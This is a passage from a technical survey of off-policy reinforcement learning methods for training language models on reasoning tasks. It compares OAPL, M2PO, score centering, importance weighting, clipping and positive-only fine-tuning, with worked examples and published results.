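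The Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, uses a method called online policy mirror descent. As Yao and colleagues restate it, the method multiplies each completion's ∇log π(y) by

$$R(y) - \bar R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

This is group-relative REINFORCE with a pull back towards μ. The Kimi derivation replaces β log Z with the mean reward R̄, an approximation that is accurate only when β is large. For the three-option example, the table shows how this affects the probabilities of the worst, middle and best options after unlimited training, if each option has its own logit.

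| β | Exact KL-regularised optimum | Mirror descent with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5%, 74.1%, 18.4% | 8.9%, 74.2%, 16.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0%, 44.8%, 55.2% | 0.1%, 77.4%, 22.5% |

At β = 0.1 the exact optimum favours the best option, but mirror descent still chooses the middle one 77% of the time. Yao and colleagues argue that the method is sound without the approximation when viewed as REINFORCE plus a squared penalty on the log-ratio. With the penalty, training does have a point to converge to, but at a small β that point can be far from the optimum of the original objective. Using the mean of the adjusted rewards as the baseline, as the pairwise loss does, avoids this problem.

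### OAPL: regression with an old generator

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, estimate β log Z directly from the group. Their method, OAPL, minimises

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \big(R(y) - \hat V\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V = \beta \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{R(y_i)/\beta}$$

μ is both the generator and the reference. When the trainer sends new parameters to the generator, it discards the old data, so that all completions in use come from a single μ.

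If V̂ is exact, the KL-regularised optimum minimises this loss. The theory uses the same β for V̂ and the log-ratio, but the experiments use different ones. For the maths runs, Ritter and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 for V̂, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the log-ratio. If half the completions earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, V̂ is 0.62 at β = 1, whereas β log Z is 0.993 at β = 0.01. No policy can then satisfy the condition for every completion. In practice, OAPL is closer to REINFORCE with a weak pull towards μ than to a regression on a known optimum.

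OAPL still worked well on old data. Ritter and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, updating the generator every 50 iterations. For comparison, they trained GRPO with an importance ratio on data at most one iteration old. OAPL had the higher pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on all three sets of competition problems, and its entropy did not collapse as GRPO's did. It also learned stably when they updated the generator every 100 iterations.

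On programming problems, they used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds on stored completions, with a lag of about 400 updates. The model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 completions and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter completions count as half.

These results show that a method without weights can learn from very old data, but not that the weights limited GRPO's performance, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in how often the generator changes. Ritter and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the KL term and the infrequent updates. They also reported the best checkpoint of each maths run and the best of four on the programming test, and they measured DeepCoder below its published score of 60.6%.

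### Advantage Matching keeps a weight

Do and colleagues fit the scaled log-ratio to the *soft advantage*, which is how much better a completion is than the policy's average after KL penalties. They prove that only the KL-regularised optimum makes the two equal everywhere. On fresh data, their loss has the same gradient as the KL-regularised objective, apart from the sign.

For old data, their experiments use

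$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \big(R(y) - \bar R\big)\right)^2$$

with the first factor held constant. This factor is the full importance ratio of the completion. Advantage Matching therefore starts from the same condition as OAPL but does not support the claim that weights are unnecessary. The generator was a copy of the model that received new parameters periodically.

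The table gives average pass@1 over six maths tests. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO without its length bias. The hybrid version also trains on written solutions from another data set.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Advantage Matching | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.6 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.8 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 45.3 |

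On five programming tests, Advantage Matching averaged 69.7 and 73.7 with two Qwen models, about one point above the best competing method each time.

Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM), one of the competing methods, uses no importance ratio. Cao and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, it has the same solution as the pairwise loss above. It averaged 41.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to Dr. GRPO. On the other two models, Do and colleagues could not find a configuration that kept it from collapsing, so a method with the right solution can evidently still be unstable.

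### Clipping with and without weights

Clipping limits how far the model moves by dropping tokens instead of pulling the model back. Yao and colleagues tested whether clipping or the importance weight lets GRPO learn from old data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with several degrees of staleness, including a fully offline run on completions from the starting model.

With ε = 0.2, GRPO performed almost identically to a version that left out the division by the standard deviation and to one that also left out the importance weights. Plain REINFORCE, which uses neither importance weights nor clipping, collapsed.

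The narrow limits make this result less surprising. Most unclipped tokens have ratios near 1, and removing a weight near 1 changes little.

Yao and colleagues ran a harder test by widening the clipping limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3, again without importance weights. A penalised token whose probability had halved therefore still counted in full. The model learned faster, and training stayed stable in every setting except the offline one. There, no version was both fast and stable, because narrow limits slowed learning and wider ones sped it up but made training less stable.

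The experiment supports dropping the weights when the generator is updated regularly. The trainer still needs μ's recorded probabilities to compute each token's ratio and decide whether to clip it.

### ASymPO: no record of the old probabilities

Keeping that record is a burden when generation and training run on separate machines. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains using only the current policy's probabilities.

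Their method, Asymmetric-Scale Policy Optimization, computes the average negative log-probability per token,

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{n} \log \pi(y)$$

and divides the completion's update by it, treating the divisor as a constant. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for a right completion, S is 0.105. If it is 0.5 for an old wrong one, S is 0.693. The right completion then gets 6.6 times as much weight.

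Liu and colleagues explain the method as a way to balance the loss. Within a group, the rewards minus their mean add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each difference by S, so unlikely failures can dominate it. Dividing by S makes the positive and negative parts of the loss equal in size again. However, training follows the gradient of the loss, and equal values do not guarantee equal gradients.

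Dividing the gradient of S by S gives the gradient of log S. The weakness is that log S for a wrong completion still rises without limit as the probability falls, although very slowly. Lowering the typical token probability from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 0.69 to log S, and adding another 0.69 requires lowering it to 0.0625. ASymPO therefore greatly weakens old penalties, but its objective can still increase without limit on a fixed data set.

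Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, SPO, which multiplies every negative weight by 0.2, giving positives 83% of the total weight. They trained three models on 4,000 MATH problems while generation ran in parallel. The table shows average pass@1 over six tests.

| Model | GRPO | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37.45 | 36.41 | 36.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.84 | 29.61 | 31.70 |
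| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.52 | 45.45 | 45.07 |

The same loss without any rescaling collapsed on all three models, as did GPG, another method without importance ratios. Removing the weights is therefore safe only if something else limits the penalties, and here a fixed factor of 0.2 was enough.

ASymPO scored within one point of GRPO on every model. Its lead on the Llama model comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The results suggest that a trainer can do without the recorded probabilities in this setting with little loss in performance, but Liu and colleagues caution that the current probabilities may not contain enough information when μ is very far from π.

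### Evidence for token weights

Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, found that token weights remained useful even with a KL term. Their update for token t is

$$r_t \left(R - b - \beta \sum_{j=t}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

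where r_t is the token's own importance ratio and y_{<t} is the text before it. Each token bears the KL cost of itself and of everything after it.

Token weights normally leave a bias, because the score depends on how μ finished the text. Bai and colleagues prove that this bias disappears at the KL-regularised optimum. There, the reward minus the remaining KL penalties depends only on the text before token t, not on which token μ sampled or how it continued. Weighting by r_t turns the average over tokens sampled from μ into an average over tokens sampled from π, and ∇log π averages to zero under π. The expected update is zero at the optimum and nowhere else. This holds for data from any mixture of old policies, as long as they cover the possible texts and the model can adjust each token's probability independently.

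To test the weights, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on data up to 16 versions old and changed only the type of weight. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 was higher with token weights than with the geometric mean of the token ratios or with no weights. With both alternatives, accuracy fell substantially during training.

The two alternatives are nearly the same method on long texts, since the geometric mean removes almost all of the correction. Their shared failure is good evidence that this update needs its token weights. It is weaker evidence against methods that have no weights by design, for two reasons:

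- The unweighted version used the mean raw reward as its baseline, and the mirror-descent example shows how far that can move the point where training settles.
- It charged each token only for later KL costs, whereas the pairwise loss applies the whole completion's log-ratio to every token.

The version without weights also had no PPO clipping, so its decline is consistent with the results of Yao and colleagues. But the decline does contradict a broader claim that adding any KL term makes importance weights unnecessary.

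The full method, Proximal KL, beat GRPO in all seven comparisons on old data, by up to 2.58 percentage points over eight maths tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Proximal KL scored 48.13% to GRPO's 47.17% at a staleness of 4, and 48.35% to 46.13% at a staleness of 16. The practical version caps each token's KL penalty and can ignore the penalties for distant tokens, so the theorem does not cover it exactly.

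Bai and colleagues also found that importance weights alone are not enough to preserve accuracy. When the generator received new parameters only every 64 updates, models with 8 and 32 billion parameters lost much of their accuracy under CISPO and under a plain policy gradient with token weights, but not under Proximal KL or GRPO, which adds clipping.

### Which updates leave the optimum in place

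Cao and colleagues ask which updates stay put once they reach the best policy. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\, w(y)\,\big(\tilde R(y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \,\big]$$

where w(y) is one weight for the whole completion and R̃ is the reward, adjusted for KL costs if there is a KL penalty. Without a KL penalty, as noted earlier, only weights in proportion to π\*(y)/μ(y) can make the best policy π\* a fixed point. With a KL penalty, their proposition allows one alternative, which is a baseline that equals β log Z at π\*.

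The mean adjusted reward of the completions from μ equals β log Z at the optimum, so it meets this condition. Every adjusted reward then equals the baseline, so how often μ generated each completion makes no difference. Without a KL penalty, this can happen only if all rewards are equal. The mean raw reward generally does not meet the condition, which is why mirror descent did not settle at the optimum in the example.

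Learning without importance weights also requires the model's tokens alone to determine what happens next. If an agent's tools return unpredictable results, the condition holds only on average, and the best policy is generally not a fixed point.

The proposition does not settle whether token weights can work. The theorem of Bai and colleagues shows that they can if the KL penalties that follow each token are also counted against it. The theorem does not cover GRPO or CISPO without those penalties.

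TOPR fits the form and passes the test in its standard setting, where rewards are +1 and −1 and there is no KL penalty. Every policy that produces only right completions is optimal in this setting. TOPR converges to the one that keeps right completions in the same proportions as μ. If a fraction p of the data is right, that policy's importance ratios are 1/p for right completions and 0 for wrong ones. TOPR's weights at that policy are 1 and 0, proportional to those ratios. Positive-only fine-tuning also passes at that policy. Plain REINFORCE fails because it still gives wrong completions a weight of 1.

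TOPR fails the test at the other optimal policies. If a model had learned to write only the shortest correct solution, TOPR would pull it back towards μ's mixture of correct solutions. With graded rewards, TOPR can settle on a policy that is not optimal. In the three-option example with a baseline of 0.58, it ends up choosing the middle option 76% of the time and the best one 24%.

### Whether a fixed point is the right standard

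A fixed point, where a model's updates cancel, matters most in long training on a fixed data set, because the model has time to approach it. If the fixed point is wrong, more training makes the model worse. The test also detects a problem that harms plain REINFORCE, whose updates never stop pushing against old failures, even when the probabilities have settled.

But an update can leave the best policy unchanged and still move every nearby policy away from it. Suppose a solution can begin with opening A or opening B. When μ finishes the text, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%. A better-trained model could finish A correctly every time and B 80% of the time, so it should always choose A. With token weights and no KL term, a model that always chooses A and finishes it correctly is at a fixed point. But if it chooses B even 1% of the time, training moves it towards B, which has the higher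 old scores, until it stops choosing A.

An update can also fail the test without harm. With the lowered baseline that Cao and colleagues interpret as pessimism, the optimum is only approximately a fixed point, but they prove the guarantee with weaker data requirements for this update.

The test also does not measure noise. The full importance ratio passes the test, but in experiments by Lei and colleagues, token weights alone beat the full product of prefix ratios on old data. Most training runs also stop, or receive fresh data, long before they reach a fixed point. The test can therefore identify methods that will eventually go wrong on a fixed data set, but it is a poor way to rank methods for a short run.

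## Stale samples in continuous training

In continuous training, the generator keeps producing completions with newer copies of the model. These completions never quite match the current policy, and the mismatch can build up in a way it cannot with a fixed data set.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The most obvious source of staleness is the delay between generating a completion and training on it. The trainer keeps updating the model while the generator is still writing with older parameters, so different parts of one completion can come from different versions of the model. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks where one attempt can take more than 100 minutes and checking it can take another 5 to 20. At one update a minute, a completion can be about 120 updates old by the time training can use it.

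The two copies can also give different results when their parameters are identical. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The generator writes one token at a time and the trainer processes a whole completion at once, so they often add the same numbers in different orders.

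*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit format. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, but this matters less once pre-training has settled the size of the model's parameters. Switching both copies to FP16 removed nearly all of the mismatch and made training more stable with several algorithms. Some systems instead *quantise* the generator, running it at lower precision to save time and memory.

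Mixture-of-experts models magnify small errors, because a tiny difference can change which experts process a token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured how much a token's log-odds differed between the training and inference copies of a model. The differences stayed close to zero in an ordinary model, but a few were very large in a mixture-of-experts model. Correcting with exact importance ratios made the theoretical bound on the gradient estimate's error more than 20 times the bound without correction.

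The paper's remedy is a cap on the ratio that tightens as the trainer becomes more confident of the token:

$$w = \min\big(\rho,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

Here p is the probability that the training software gives the token. With λ = 2, the cap is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would not reduce the second token's weight even if the generator gave it a probability of only 0.5, which is a much larger error in log-odds than a similar ratio would be for the first token. Training with the new cap gave the highest average accuracy over five maths tests on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

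*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) instead uses a form of routing replay in which the trainer reuses the generator's choice of experts. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out a drawback of this method, that training then improves a model with forced experts rather than one that chooses its own.

Importance weights leave another problem unsolved, which Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training with these weights improves the model as the training software computes it, but users receive the model as the generation software computes it.

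### How a small bias feeds on itself

Suppose a model can begin a sentence with "So" or "Thus", and the completion gets a reward of +1 either way, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each word a probability of 50%. A rounding error in the generator adds 0.1 to the gap between the two logits, which raises the generator's probability of "So" to 52.5%. If that gap is the model's only parameter and the learning rate is 1, each update increases the gap by μ − π on average, where μ is the generator's probability of "So" and π is the trainer's.

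With a frozen generator, the trainer's probability of "So" rises to 52.5% and stops, because μ − π is then zero. If the generator receives the trainer's parameters after every update, the same error adds another 0.1 to the new gap each time, so μ − π never reaches zero. The trainer's probability of "So" reaches about 86% after 100 updates and 99% after 1,000, although the reward never favoured it.

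The size of a mismatch is a poor predictor of whether it will destabilise training. Marek and Ryabinin point out that supervised fine-tuning can be stable on completions from an entirely different model, while reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors.

### Drift, signal and score centering

Statisticians call the gradient ∇log π of a sampled token its *score*, which has nothing to do with the reward. Write s for the score of the token that the generator wrote, and s̄ for the average score over all the tokens it could have written at that point:

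$$\bar s = \sum_v \mu(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v)$$

Marek and Ryabinin split the average update at that point into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,\, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, so it carries no information about which token is better. It moves π towards the generator where the average reward is positive and away from it where the average is negative. On fresh data s̄ is zero, so the drift disappears. The signal is a covariance, which is zero if every token leads to the same reward.

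In the yes-or-no question from the background section, the trainer is right with probability 0.8. The score is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one, so if the generator is right with probability 0.7, s̄ is −0.1. The average reward is then 0.4, and the average update is 0.38, the sum of a drift of −0.04 and a signal of 0.42.

Subtracting the group's mean reward would remove the drift here, because the whole completion is one choice, but not in longer completions. There, the expected reward is above the group's mean after a promising opening and below it after a mistake, so the drift remains at the points where there is something to learn.

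*Score centering* subtracts the average score instead:

$$R\,(s - \bar s)$$

For the logits, s is a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus π's probabilities, and s̄ is μ's probabilities minus π's. Subtracting s̄ from s cancels π's probabilities and leaves the same vector of 1 and 0s minus μ's probabilities. Centering therefore gives the ordinary softmax update with the generator's probabilities in place of the trainer's.

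The centred update in the example averages 0.42, whereas fresh samples would give 0.32. For a single update, this is a worse estimate than the 0.38 without any correction. Centring helps over many updates because the centred update averages zero wherever the choice of token makes no difference to the reward, as with "So" and "Thus", so no bias can build up there.

An importance ratio on each token also cancels the drift, and it corrects the signal too, but it can become very large for rare tokens. Capping or masking the ratio brings some of the drift back. Centering can remove what remains if it subtracts the average of the weighted scores, where w is the capped or masked ratio:

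$$R\,\Big(w\,s - \sum_v \mu(v)\, w(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v)\Big)$$

Centering requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one it sampled. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 completions with 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store the generator's probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and use the trainer's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This worked as well as exact centering in all their tests, and the running time was within 1% of that of the other methods.

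### Tests of score centering

Marek and Ryabinin compared the methods by applying each to REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline. In their staleness test, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on the number puzzle Countdown and gave the generator new parameters only every 64 updates, so the data was 31.5 updates old on average. Centering combined with a truncated or masked ratio did best, ahead of centering alone, probably because the generator was sometimes so far behind that both the signal and the drift needed correcting.

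PPO and DAPO also passed this test, but they collapsed when the generator ran in 8-bit integers. Their clipping suits ratio changes caused by policy updates, and rounding errors change the ratios in a different pattern. With the 8-bit generator, centering worked equally well with and without a ratio.

Another test used a fixed random offset in the generator's parameters, and a larger mismatch led to earlier collapse. Truncation was stable with the smallest of three offsets, but collapsed after about 180 updates with the middle one and about 40 with the largest. Only the methods that included centering remained stable with the largest offset.

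The next table adds score centering to the earlier comparison of truncation and masking on a 30-billion-parameter model, and shows accuracy on the training problems. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the generator reuses.

| Generator | No correction | Truncation | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| The same, with a 4-bit cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
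| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

TOPR was among the methods that ended below 5% in the bottom row, though this was a single run. It gives correct completions full weight, so it doesn't correct for their drift. Its ratio for wrong completions also multiplies together the rounding errors of hundreds of tokens, which makes the size of each penalty partly random.

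To save compute, Marek and Ryabinin used a severe mismatch and limited completions to 1,024 tokens as a substitute for long runs with a milder mismatch. This is reasonable if drift accumulates steadily, but they did not do the long runs. In the mildest setting of the 30-billion-parameter test, no correction was needed for 800 steps.

### Clipping with data up to 32 updates old

Hou (2026) tested staleness alone in a small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A 1-billion-parameter model generated solutions to GSM8K problems in batches of 256. The trainer used each batch for 32 consecutive updates, with eight solutions per update, before the model generated more. Four versions differed only in how they handled the age of the data. Training on fresh data reached 52.6% on held-out problems.

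| Treatment of old data | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the age | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Token ratio without clipping | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Token ratio with GRPO's clipping | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO | 52.3% | 53.1% |

The clipped methods matched training on fresh data, and the other two lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. The exact token ratio did no better than leaving the ratio out, and in one run it did worse. Hou attributes this to a few tokens whose ratios had moved far from 1. The gap between clipped and unclipped versions is much larger than the difference between runs. However, the reference figure comes from a single run, which also used far larger batches per update.

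By contrast, Lei and colleagues found that GRPO performed poorly on old data. When they delayed every batch by two training steps, its reward was substantially lower and fluctuated widely. Hou's trainer used the first solutions of each batch while they were still fresh. Hou's solutions also averaged only 100 to 140 tokens, which limits how unlikely the text before a token can become.

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) describes how stale data affect GRPO before accuracy falls. As the data get older, entropy drops faster, clipping removes more tokens and penalised examples dominate the gradient. The method adjusts the clipping limits during training to restore the balance between rewarded and penalised examples.

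### M2PO and data 256 updates old

Zheng, Zhao and Chen asked whether old data lack useful information or algorithms fail to use it. They stored each batch and trained on it k updates later, using each completion once. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, learning slowed and final accuracy fell as k rose from 0 to 256.

They then removed the clipping and kept the ratio. On data 256 updates old, the model at first learned much faster than with clipping, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, but later collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse". The fast early learning is good evidence that the old completions still contained most of what the model needed, and that clipping was discarding part of it.

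On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped only 1.22% of tokens when training on old data and 0.05% on fresh data, but the clipped tokens were important. They tended to be words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", at points where the model spread its probability over several possible continuations.

Their method, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the batch:

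1. It considers only the tokens that PPO could clip, which are rewarded tokens with a ratio above 1 and penalised tokens with a ratio below 1.
2. It computes the average of (ln r)² over these tokens.
3. If the average exceeds 0.04, it drops the token with the largest value and repeats the check.
4. The remaining tokens keep their full ratios as weights.

Suppose 99 rewarded tokens have a ratio of 1.1 and one has a ratio of 3. The average squared log ratio is about 0.02, so M2PO keeps all 100 tokens, while PPO would clip the one with a ratio of 3. If four of the 100 tokens had a ratio of 3, M2PO would drop two of them.

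The table gives average accuracy over eight maths tests.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

GRPO lost between 2.6 and 10.6 points, and M2PO recovered nearly all of that loss or more than all of it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, M2PO ended at almost the same accuracy for every sample age from 0 to 256, so the experiments did not reach the age at which M2PO fails. As in several earlier comparisons, each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* also concludes that old data stay useful far beyond the usual limits if something controls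 the local instability.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen tried five other methods on the Llama model with data 256 updates old. GSPO stayed stable but lost accuracy. Most of the others, which included TOPR and CISPO, broke down early. The researchers also added truncation to GRPO to correct only the rounding mismatch, but this did not make up for the age of the data.

Limiting a group of ratios together has some theoretical support. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that caps the average ratio of a group at 1 + ε instead of capping each ratio. For small ε, the part of the error bound that depends on delay grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

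### ScaleRL and long training runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested which choices still matter after a great deal of training. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. They fitted each run's accuracy on held-out problems to a curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

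C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches during the run. The model makes half of its total gain by C_mid, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

One study compared two ways of producing off-policy data with an 8-billion-parameter model. In one, the generator writes a large batch and the trainer splits it into several updates. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generator receives new parameters after every update, even in the middle of a completion, and the trainer waits if it gets too far ahead of the generator. Both approached a similar performance ceiling, but PipelineRL got there with much less computation. A maximum lag of four or eight updates worked best.

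Replacing DAPO with either CISPO or GSPO raised the ceiling substantially. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the rounding mismatch, also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61.

Both effects shrank in the final recipe, ScaleRL, which combines CISPO, 32-bit precision in the last layer, PipelineRL with a maximum lag of eight, and several other choices. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time, all the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin of error. Replacing CISPO with DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs made half their gains with the same amount of computation, the DAPO run would need about 16% more computation than the CISPO run to make 90% of its gain.

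ScaleRL uses CISPO because it is easier to set up than DAPO or GSPO. Capping CISPO's importance weights at 4, 5 or 8 gave nearly the same results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the performance at which training levelled off. GSPO was also insensitive to its clipping limits once they were about ten times as wide as the published ones, but several GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger mixture-of-experts model. A ScaleRL run of 100,000 processor-hours stayed close to the curve fitted to its first half.

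These results support a capped token ratio for long runs with little lag. They do not extend to very old data. In tests by Zheng, Zhao and Chen, CISPO broke down on such data even with a much tighter cap. Lei and colleagues saw CISPO collapse even without added delay, so its stability in ScaleRL probably depends partly on other parts of the recipe, possibly length control. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of completions were cut off at the length limit, and importance weights do not address this problem.

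### When the generator never updates

With a fixed data set, the pull towards the generator helps keep training stable. AsymRE is designed to strengthen this pull by lowering the baseline.

Score centering could therefore do harm on a fixed data set. For a single choice in which every option has its own logit, the average centred push on option y is

$$\mu(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big)$$

This push does not depend on π, so it does not weaken as the model changes. It is identical to AsymRE's push with the baseline set to the average reward, which in the three-option example leads the model to choose the middle option every time. An importance ratio would make the update depend on π again. Marek and Ryabinin tested centering only with generators they kept refreshing.

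TOPR gives correct completions full weight, which helps on a fixed data set but allows drift when the generator is refreshed.

Hou's result for clipping also depends on new data, because clipping eventually stops PPO from learning on a fixed data set. M2PO has a similar limitation. Its data were old, but after the first 256 updates they came from steadily better versions of the model.

The influence of old examples has to be limited in continuous training as well as in training on a fixed data set. Unclipped importance ratios failed on Hou's data and on data 256 updates old, and they made the model worse in TOPR's stress test on a fixed data set. Ignoring the age of penalised completions lowered accuracy in Hou's continuous training and caused collapse when the data set was fixed.

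Rounding errors matter much less in offline training. They make the recorded probabilities slightly wrong, but the generator never copies the trainer's parameters, so the errors cannot feed back and grow. Training only on correct completions does not use those probabilities.

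## Positive-only fine-tuning compared with using both kinds of example

Training only on correct completions is the simplest way to learn from old data. Discarding the failures avoids the problems that penalising them can cause, but it also discards whatever they could have taught the model. Published comparisons disagree about how much that is.

### From STaR to RAFT

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a typical version called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which Dong and colleagues published in 2023. One round works as follows:

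1. The current model writes several completions for each problem.
2. A checker scores them, and the trainer keeps only those with the highest reward.
3. The current model trains to raise the log-probability of the completions that remain.

The updated model then writes the completions for the next round.

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, works in much the same way but retrains the original model in every round instead of continuing from the latest one. It also generates only one completion per problem, always choosing the most likely token. For problems the model can't yet solve unaided, STaR produces positive examples by putting the correct answer in the prompt and asking for reasoning that leads to it. ReST and ReST-EM, both from 2023, follow the same pattern. Le Roux and colleagues note that these methods differ mainly in which data they include.

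### Reasons to discard the failures

The objective in positive-only fine-tuning has an upper bound, so training is stable even when the data are very old. Training also doesn't require μ's probabilities, so the data can mix solutions from people, other models and earlier versions of the same model. There are no clipping limits, KL coefficient or baseline to tune. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data still matter, and both complicate some of the comparisons below.

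Failures are also a cruder signal than successes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer may give too little information about what went wrong, because most steps of the solution can be sound. They add that lowering the probability of such completions is less stable than imitating correct ones.

Discarding failures saves some computation, but usually not much. Suppose two thirds of the completions are wrong, and generation takes 70% of the time per step, as in one of the systems that Gholipour and colleagues cite. Training on just the remaining third cuts the total time by only about 20%, because the model still has to generate all the completions.

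### What the failures could teach

A success shows the model one solution that works, but it gives no information about the alternatives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.4 and by method B, which is also correct, with probability 0.1. It makes a particular mistake, C, with probability 0.1, and does other things the rest of the time. A batch contains one completion that uses A and one that makes mistake C. Treating whole completions as options of one softmax, the changes in their logits, up to the learning rate, are:

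| Training signal | Method A | Method B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A alone | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reward for A and full penalty for C | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Positive-only training pushes the unsampled correct method down exactly as hard as the mistake. The penalty tells the two apart.

On hard problems, incorrect completions may be the only examples available. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 attempts will contain no correct completion, in which case the model learns nothing from them under positive-only training.

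*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) made an early case for training on failures, and its full title puts the gain in efficiency at eightfold. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found that near misses provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, however, near misses were also the failures that most reduced the probability of correct completions. A nearly correct solution contains the most useful information about where the mistake is, but a single penalty for the whole completion does not isolate that mistake.

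### TOPR against successes alone

Le Roux and colleagues tested the value of failures by removing them from the GSM8K data. Training on the remaining successes was stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with TOPR on the full set. TOPR also did better under majority voting, so it needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. Most of its advantage came from test questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly. The results on MATH were similar.

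This comparison is flawed because positive-only training made about a third fewer updates. Each method made one pass over its data, and positive-only training left out the wrong completions, which were about a third of the total for GSM8K. At the low learning rate in these experiments, the extra updates from using both kinds of example could have affected the results.

The experiments that varied the baseline provide some evidence that the number of updates doesn't explain the whole difference. A baseline of −1 gives failures zero weight but leaves them in the data set, so the number of batches stays the same. Accuracy was still markedly lower than at the best setting, which gave failures 80 to 90% of the weight.

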